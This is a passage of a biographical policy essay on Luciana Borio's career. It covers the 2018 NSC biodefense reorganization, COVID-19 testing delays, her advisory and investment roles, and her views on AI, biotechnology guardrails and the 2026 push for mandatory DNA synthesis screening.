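Jeremy Konyndyk, who had led foreign disaster assistance at USAID under Obama, was among the first to criticize the 2018 reorganization. He told the Press Herald that the administration seemed to "actively unlearn the lessons we learned through very hard experience". Ron Klain, who had coordinated Obama's Ebola response, told Government Executive that he thought epidemics would always come second to nuclear and chemical weapons, that no senior person would work on epidemics full time, and that the merged team would pay more attention to deliberate attacks than to natural outbreaks, which are more common.

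The argument resumed in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread across the country. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, wrote that Trump had "dissolved" it and that the country had lost valuable time as a result. Morrison answered that the administration had combined three overlapping directorates, which covered arms control, weapons terrorism, and global health and biodefense. He argued that the NSC staff had grown to nearly 400 people and needed cutting, and that the combined unit was "stronger because related expertise could be commingled". He added that later cuts had not touched the biodefense staff, and cited as evidence their work on the National Biodefense Strategy of 2018, the influenza order and the Ebola response.

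The two sides' language makes their disagreement about the facts sound larger than it is. The separate directorate ended, its head left and was not replaced, and experts such as Borio stayed and kept working on the same subjects. An administration official said much the same in 2018: "We lost a little bit of the leadership, but the expertise remains."

Just Security argues that directors such as Borio were highly capable but could no longer easily reach the people who made decisions. This is plausible, since a director's power comes mainly from being able to get a senior official's attention. CNN (2020) reported that the official who took over similar duties had less authority than Ziemer.

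Morrison's list shows that the staff could still produce work. The biodefense strategy, which Congress had wanted by March 2017, came out only after the merger, although Ziemer had overseen much of the earlier work on it. But writing a strategy is a poor test of how a team would perform in an emergency, and the Ebola outbreaks never seriously threatened the United States.

Nearly everyone in this argument was defending something they had built or run. Thomas Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had less at stake. He had only praise for Hall but thought the change was a mistake, because the team now had to worry about North Korea and Iran as well.

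### In-Q-Tel

Borio left the NSC in March 2019 for In-Q-Tel, according to Science's *What Changes Is the Commitment*. In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests in young companies whose technology might be useful to American intelligence agencies, and helps adapt it to their needs. Its main goal is to get an agency something it can use, such as a sensor that detects a pathogen, whereas an ordinary venture capital fund mainly aims to sell its shares at a profit. Tara O'Toole, Borio's former boss at the Center for Biosecurity, also worked there.

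The Council on Foreign Relations lists Borio as a "vice president" at In-Q-Tel, Carnegie as "vice president of technical staff" and NTI as "senior vice president". A promotion might explain the difference. The council dates the job from 2019 to 2021. None of the three names a company she invested in or a technology she chose. The job left her free to criticize the government in public, which would have been much harder at the White House.

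### "Act now"

On January 28, 2020, when the United States had only a handful of known coronavirus cases, Borio published *Act Now to Prevent an American Epidemic* in The Wall Street Journal with Gottlieb, who had by then left the FDA. They wrote that there was "still an opening to prevent a grim outcome". The subheading listed "quarantines, flu vaccines and other steps". Flu vaccines can't stop a coronavirus, but having fewer flu patients would free hospital beds and make the new disease easier to spot.

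According to the article, airport screening, then in place at 20 airports, could "at most buy time". Some infected travelers would have no symptoms, and checkpoints had no rapid test to distinguish the others from people with other respiratory illnesses.

Two days later, Borio explained how she wanted the time used in an NPR interview, WVTF's *Expert Says There Is Time To Prevent A U.S. Coronavirus Epidemic* (2020). Every sample in the country had to go to the CDC, and hospitals had to isolate patients for the few days it took to get a result. She wanted tests done at or near the bedside, and she wanted private companies to make them, since they supply most of the tests that hospitals use in normal times. Past outbreaks had shown that the CDC couldn't keep up once the numbers grew.

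Another problem was that doctors were deciding whom to suspect of infection by asking about travel to China or contact with a traveler. Once the virus was spreading locally, many patients would have no such link, and nothing else would distinguish them from people with a cold. The problem would have been familiar to Borio from the postal workers who died of anthrax in 2001.

In their second article, on February 4, Borio and Gottlieb wrote that a pandemic seemed inevitable. *Viewpoints*, KFF Health News' digest of opinion pieces, included it under a headline about the need for American doctors to monitor pneumonias, probably a reference to their advice. Testing patients with unexplained pneumonia would find cases that asking about travel would miss.

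The government moved quickly on travel. By February 2 it had barred most foreign nationals who had recently been in China, as the February article acknowledged. Testing went much more slowly. The health department declared an emergency on January 31, the FDA authorized the CDC's test on February 4, and the CDC announced on February 6 that it had begun shipping kits to other laboratories. These dates come from a Daily Journal editorial, *ANOTHER VIEWPOINT*, which asked why the declaration had taken a month. For MERS, another coronavirus, the department had acted before the United States had any cases.

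State and local laboratories then tried out the kits and found that one ingredient was faulty, and the test was shelved, according to Science's *In bid to rapidly expand coronavirus testing, U.S. agency abruptly changes rules* (2020). Many other laboratories could make their own tests but could not use them without the FDA's permission. AACC, an association for laboratory medicine, complained that this requirement was "significantly thwarting" testing while the CDC's flawed test was the only one available.

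The law on emergency use authorization was meant to get unapproved products to patients sooner, but in this emergency it added a step for hospital laboratories. They had long developed tests for their own use under a separate set of federal rules, and had traditionally responded fast to new epidemics, as Evans and Clayton (2020) explain in *Deadly Delay*. FDA guidance now indicated that these tests needed an emergency use authorization.

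The FDA changed its testing policy on February 29, thirty-two days after the first article. Qualified laboratories could start using a test as soon as they had checked that it worked, and had 15 days to send the agency their data. Hahn (2020) stressed in *Remarks by FDA Commissioner Stephen Hahn* that the standard for authorization had not changed and that the FDA would still check the tests itself afterward.

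Borio correctly said in January that relying on the CDC alone would not work, and a month later the government opened testing to other laboratories. She expected too many samples for one agency to handle, but the first problem was that the CDC's kit didn't work. In the NPR interview, she said the CDC was doing everything it could and didn't mention the FDA's rules, which she knew better than almost anyone. Gottlieb raised the legal obstacles in public soon afterward.

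The delay also bears on the argument about the NSC. The health department had to declare the emergency, the CDC had to make the kits, and the FDA had to decide who else could test. Ziemer's directorate had existed to coordinate such agencies. A senior official in that role might have noticed in early February that the whole plan depended on one kit. But the White House could not have fixed the faulty ingredient, and nobody knows how many days better coordination would have saved.

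### The Biden transition

Joe Biden announced a COVID-19 Advisory Board on November 9, 2020, two days after news organizations called the presidential election for him. Borio was one of its 13 initial members. Science called her "the rarest of rare birds" for having served in Trump's White House and then on Biden's transition. The board's chairs were David Kessler, a former FDA commissioner, Vivek Murthy, a former surgeon general, and Marcella Nunez-Smith, a Yale physician who studied unequal access to health care. Another member was Rick Bright, a former head of BARDA who had filed a whistleblower complaint against the Trump administration.

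The board advised President-elect Biden and his staff on how to handle the pandemic, including testing and vaccines, once he took office. It had no authority over any agency. The Trump administration continued to run the response, including the first vaccinations in December, until January 20, 2021, when Biden became president and the board's work ended.

Little of the board's advice can be traced to Borio personally. NTI mentions her membership but doesn't credit her with any recommendation, and the Council on Foreign Relations leaves the board out of her biography. In January 2021 Biden reversed the decision that had changed her job in 2018, restoring a separate NSC directorate for global health security and biodefense and bringing Cameron back to lead it.

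## The Council on Foreign Relations, venture capital and views on AI, 2020–2026

While still at In-Q-Tel, Borio joined a task force that the Council on Foreign Relations had formed to draw lessons from COVID-19. Its chairs were Sylvia Mathews Burwell, Obama's former health secretary, and Frances Fragos Townsend, George W. Bush's former homeland security adviser. The group released its report on October 8, 2020, according to Axios' *How to prevent the next pandemic* (2020). A month later, Borio joined Biden's COVID-19 Advisory Board.

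*Improving Pandemic Preparedness* (2020), a Council on Foreign Relations task force report, concluded that years of planning had produced only an illusion of preparedness because governments had not funded or carried out their plans. It called the American response "deeply flawed", saying that the federal government had lost weeks it could have spent building up testing and contact tracing, and that states had then resorted to closing businesses. It cited two epidemiologists' estimate that issuing social-distancing guidelines two weeks earlier in March would have cut early death rates by 83%. That estimate depends on people changing their behavior as readily in early March, when few Americans had died, as they did later.

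It also found that the leading measures of preparedness had not predicted which countries would do well. A country could have the right laboratories and plans and still fail to use them in time.

The main recommendations were:

- a senior White House official in charge of pandemic preparedness
- continued American membership of the World Health Organization, which Trump had decided to leave
- an independent commission to review the CDC's early performance
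- a national system for testing and contact tracing that could expand quickly
- a voluntary network of hospitals around the world that would share anonymized data on admissions, so that outbreak warnings would depend less on governments' willingness to report
- more varied suppliers of essential medicines and equipment, to reduce dependence on countries such as China

Biden restored the White House office in 2021, but a workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CGSR (2026), lists the White House's central coordinating function among the biosecurity institutions that the government had since stood down.

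Borio's own views are clearer in a supplementary statement she joined than in the consensus report. In *Additional and Dissenting Views*, Besser, Borio and colleagues wrote that officials took weeks to recognize that COVID-19 was hitting people of color disproportionately. They wanted health agencies to consult the worst affected communities before a pandemic and, from its start, to publish data by race, disability and income-related measures such as zip code. Mitchell Daniels, a former governor of Indiana, refused to endorse the main report, objecting that it ignored the costs of restrictions and proposed new spending but no cuts.

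The council later made Borio its senior fellow for global health. Its biography of her gives no starting date, but the task force's member list gives In-Q-Tel as her only affiliation, so she probably started after October 2020. The National Academy of Medicine elected her a member in 2021, according to ARCH Venture Partners.

### A strategy for living with COVID-19

In January 2022, during the Omicron wave, six former advisers to Biden's transition published three opinion pieces in JAMA that criticized parts of the government's response, as reported in Advisory Board's *Former Biden advisers* (2022). Borio wrote the one on drugs and vaccines with Rick Bright and Ezekiel Emanuel, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania. It went online on January 6, according to *A National Strategy for the “New Normal” of Life With COVID* (2022).

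In *A National Strategy for COVID-19 Medical Countermeasures*, Borio, Bright and Emanuel (2022) set the goal of a "new normal" in which infections, hospitalizations and deaths from all respiratory viruses together would be no higher than in the worst flu years before the pandemic. Counting the viruses together makes sense for hospitals, which have the same number of beds whichever virus their patients have. But adopting this goal means accepting a bad flu season's number of deaths as normal, which is a political choice as much as a medical one.

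The authors wanted new vaccines that would reduce infection and spread as well as severe illness. They called for more genetic sequencing of the virus, vaccines matched to new variants, and research on other doses and ways of giving them. They judged the antiviral Paxlovid more effective than molnupiravir, which also raised concerns about mutations and birth defects, according to ContagionLive's *COVID-19 Medical Countermeasures on a National Scale* (2022).

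They also warned that good drugs could do little if testing and treatment were badly coordinated. Antivirals work best in the first days of illness. If a patient waits two days for a test, two more for the result and another two for a prescription, the drug may arrive too late to help. Borio had made a similar point in January 2020 about bedside tests for isolating patients.

### Investing, and other interests

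At ARCH, Borio helps find, assess and develop investments in drug manufacturing, clinical development, new kinds of treatment and neglected medical needs. The firm does not say which companies she has worked on. She still practices medicine part-time at Johns Hopkins, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which lists these affiliations:

| Organization | What it does | Borio's role |
|---|---|---|
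| ARCH Venture Partners | Invests in young science companies | Venture partner |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | Funds vaccines against epidemic diseases | Scientific advisory board member |
| Eagle Pharmaceuticals | Develops and sells drugs | Board member |
| Goldman Sachs | Investment bank | Consultant |
| Insulet | Makes insulin pumps | Board member |
| Johns Hopkins University School of Medicine | Teaching, research and patient care | Part-time assistant professor |
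| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | Works to reduce nuclear and biological threats | Board member |
| Noblis | Advises government on science and technology | Trustee |

ARCH matters most for judging her policy arguments. A firm that backs new medicines gains from light regulation, fast clinical trials and public money for basic science, and she has argued for all three. Eagle and Insulet also sell products that the FDA regulates. CEPI is connected to her calls for better pandemic vaccines, but as a nonprofit coalition it gives her less of a financial interest. NTI campaigns for tighter control of dangerous biology rather than lighter regulation.

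These interests are a reason to check her arguments carefully, but some of her views predate the interests. In 2016, as an FDA official, she told Congress that regulators could accept more risk to get products into trials quickly.

### What she expects from AI

Borio made her fullest public comments on AI in an episode of The Interconnect, the podcast on which she also talked about D.A. Henderson. The Council on Foreign Relations released the episode on March 27, 2025. The other guest was Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University.

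She told the host that AI was "influencing everything" in medicine. She said it would help researchers choose which molecules in the body to target and then find drugs that act on them. It would also affect how researchers evaluate those drugs in trials, how they watch for problems after approval, and how patients receive care. She expected patients to get accurate information suited to their circumstances and to make more decisions for themselves.

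Most of this is too general to check because she named no AI system or drug and gave no dates. Her most specific idea was that AI might explain a vaccine's risks and benefits for a particular person. She said people are bad at judging risk and no longer accept a claim just because a scientist makes it. She also said health officials should respect someone who understood the risks and benefits and still declined the vaccine.

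A single public recommendation has to cover both a healthy student and a 75-year-old with lung disease, so tailoring it can be useful. But a personal estimate needs data on similar people. If a trial enrolled few patients over 75, AI can describe the result more clearly but can't supply the missing evidence. Borio's earlier argument for well-designed trials therefore also applies to AI-tailored advice.

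### Guardrails and China

The host then asked what principles should govern the risks of biotechnology. Borio said the risks were real and that people should be "clear-eyed about them", but she mostly warned against overregulation. She said guardrails restrain people trying to do good science but are "simply speed bumps" for those who intend harm. She worried that very strict safety systems would hold back medicines that could relieve a great deal of suffering.

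She preferred a culture of responsibility in which biologists avoid "silly experiments", along with resilient systems for responding when something goes wrong. Earlier in the conversation, she had praised a partnership between England's National Health Service and Oxford Nanopore Technologies to detect pathogens across the country. Her speed-bump argument was about biotechnology in general, and she did not apply it to AI models.

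China's progress was another reason she wanted American science to move faster. She had long doubted the strength of the country's biotechnology industry because of concerns about its capital markets and the integrity of its data and regulators. By 2025 she had changed her mind and thought China was "clearly outpacing us". New companies were building on Chinese intellectual property, American firms depended on Chinese manufacturers, and China ran clinical trials much faster.

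These are good reasons to take the industry seriously, though she gave no figures for them. They also don't resolve her original worry about data, because a quick trial can still be unreliable. She didn't say what had reassured her.

The comparison also gives little support to her case against guardrails. She blamed America's position on slow trials, strained funding, and policies that disrupted basic science and kept talent away. None of these is a rule against misusing biology, and the government could fix all of them while making the rules on dangerous organisms stricter. She advised the new administration to pay attention to biology, attract talent and fund science properly, which fits that reading. She said people around the Oval Office "get very anxious when you say the word biology".

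### How much a 60% vaccine leaves undone

Borio still thought, as she had in 2018, that another pandemic was certain and that influenza was the most likely cause. She said on the podcast that officials were too confident because they knew how to make flu vaccines. She said a vaccine that needed two doses and was 60% effective in healthy adults would still leave "a lot of people dying".

She gave no other numbers, but an invented example shows what she meant. Assume that:

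- a country has 100 million people
- without a vaccine, 30 million would be infected and 300,000 would die
- everyone is vaccinated in time, and the vaccine prevents 60% of deaths

Deaths then fall to 300,000 × (1 − 0.6) = 120,000. The vaccine saves 180,000 people, but the pandemic is still a disaster.

The third assumption is optimistic. Making the vaccine takes months, and the second dose comes weeks after the first. Suppose a third of the deaths, 100,000, happen before anyone is protected, only 70% of people get both doses, and one dose does nothing. Of the remaining 200,000 deaths, the vaccine prevents 200,000 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 84,000. That leaves a total of 216,000 deaths, so a "60% effective" vaccine has reduced deaths by only 28%.

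The example can also overstate deaths, because it ignores the effect of vaccines on spread. If each infected person would otherwise infect 1.5 others, but everyone had already received a vaccine that blocked 60% of infections, each case would lead to only 0.6 new ones on average. The outbreak would shrink, and far fewer than 120,000 people would die. Delivering the same vaccine sooner could therefore save more lives than making it somewhat more effective. At the White House, Borio had used this argument to support replacing egg-based production.

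Borio concluded that the country also needed new kinds of treatment, and that technology had made them feasible. A good antiviral can save people whom the vaccine failed to protect or never reached.

### Testing the speed-bump argument

The speed-bump argument depends on who the attacker is. For example, many companies that make synthetic DNA to order already compare the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the buyer has a legitimate reason for wanting it. A well-equipped state laboratory could get around this screening by making the DNA itself, but someone with a grudge and little training may have no other way to get it, so a refusal could end the attempt.

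Even a barrier that only delays an attacker can help if someone is looking for them. Suppose investigators have a 5% chance each month of noticing the preparations. If the work takes two months, they have about a 10% chance of catching the attacker in time. If a barrier stretches the work to twelve months, the chance is 46%. But if the monthly chance is only 0.5%, the same delay raises the chance of catching the attacker from 1% to 6%. Whether the delay justifies the burden on honest researchers depends heavily on how good the investigators are.

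The historical record gives Borio some support. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a study in which biological agents account for 0.02% of terrorist attacks. According to CGSR's workshop summary, there is no good explanation for why these attacks are so rare, because the technical barriers seem low. One possibility in the summary is that the taboo against these weapons is stronger than people assume. If so, guardrails may have had little to do with the rarity of attacks, and a culture of responsibility may matter more than it seems to.

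But a taboo doesn't restrain the rare person who rejects it. Borio's objection to guardrails applies at least as strongly to a professional culture, which also works best on people who mean well. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks was a biodefense scientist, so neither his profession's norms nor controls on outsiders would have stopped him. Culture is much better at preventing reckless experiments and accidents.

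A resilient response is the strongest part of her alternative because it helps against any attacker and against natural outbreaks. But her vaccine example is about the damage that remains even when a response works. Endy made a related objection on the podcast, saying that no general wins by always waiting for the next attack. The greater the expected losses after a response, the stronger the case for preventing some outbreaks.

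Her warning about overregulation is therefore most convincing against rules that slow a lot of useful research but barely hinder an attacker. It doesn't show that a low-burden barrier is useless just because a skilled person could get past it.

### The 2026 calls for stronger rules

On June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists, security experts and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories also wanted the rules to cover RNA and the machines that make DNA, and to require companies to keep records of what they sold.

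They wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about difficult laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. They called the evidence about present danger "genuinely mixed", but thought AI might well reduce the lack of knowledge that has kept most would-be attackers from getting biological weapons. That would make physical barriers such as DNA screening more important.

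The demand for records answers part of the speed-bump argument. An attacker might split an order into pieces that look harmless and buy them from several companies. Screening might miss every piece, but investigators could later use the records to trace them, and that risk could deter some people. It would be less likely to deter someone who expected to die or didn't mind being caught.

The letter is also relevant to Borio's worry about overregulation. Manufacturers had screened orders voluntarily since 2009. Executives from Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which would have to follow the new rules, signed the letter. Their support suggests that the burden is tolerable, although large companies that already screen may find a legal requirement easier to meet than small competitors. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill early in the year to require screening,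 with exemptions for clearly harmless products.

The bill was still stalled in October, when Raj Panjabi called for agreed warning signs that would trigger specific actions in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026). He based the idea on a case from 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a man in a Cambodian village and killed his daughter. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi's team had already decided that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised waiting.

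For AI, Panjabi proposed three triggers:

1. Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgment. The paired action is independent testing of AI models before release.
2. Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA company, or runs it through an automated laboratory. The action is to require watermarks and tracing tools for biological design software.
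3. Evidence shows that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The action is wider screening at DNA companies, at laboratories that customers operate remotely, and of benchtop DNA machines.

Triggers could meet Borio's concern better than blanket rules do, because the heaviest restrictions would apply only once there was evidence. Panjabi also agreed that an AI model that can write a protocol can't carry it out, since an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory. But several of his actions are needed to notice the triggers. Without tracing tools, a DNA company may not know that AI designed a sequence, and without independent tests, the first sign that a beginner has succeeded could be an outbreak. The Cambodian trigger worked because the emergency-room data already existed. So at least some of the testing and tracing would have to come first, and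 "greatly reduced" would have to be defined numerically.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, of which Panjabi is a member, published *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* in July 2026. The update recommends investing both in AI for disease surveillance and new countermeasures, which is close to Borio's emphasis on response, and in safeguards and tests for AI models.

Borio did not sign the June letter, although Endy and NTI's chief executive, Christine Wormuth, did. She also did not sign NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which warns that AI is likely to make biological attacks easier and calls for technical guardrails. She sits on NTI's board, but neither her seat nor the missing signature shows whether she agrees with the statement.

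The public record of Borio's views on AI consists of a few minutes of conversation from March 2025, more than a year before AI companies asked Congress for compulsory screening. She also spoke on a 2023 Milken Institute panel, *AI's Moment in Health*, but the published program contains none of her remarks.
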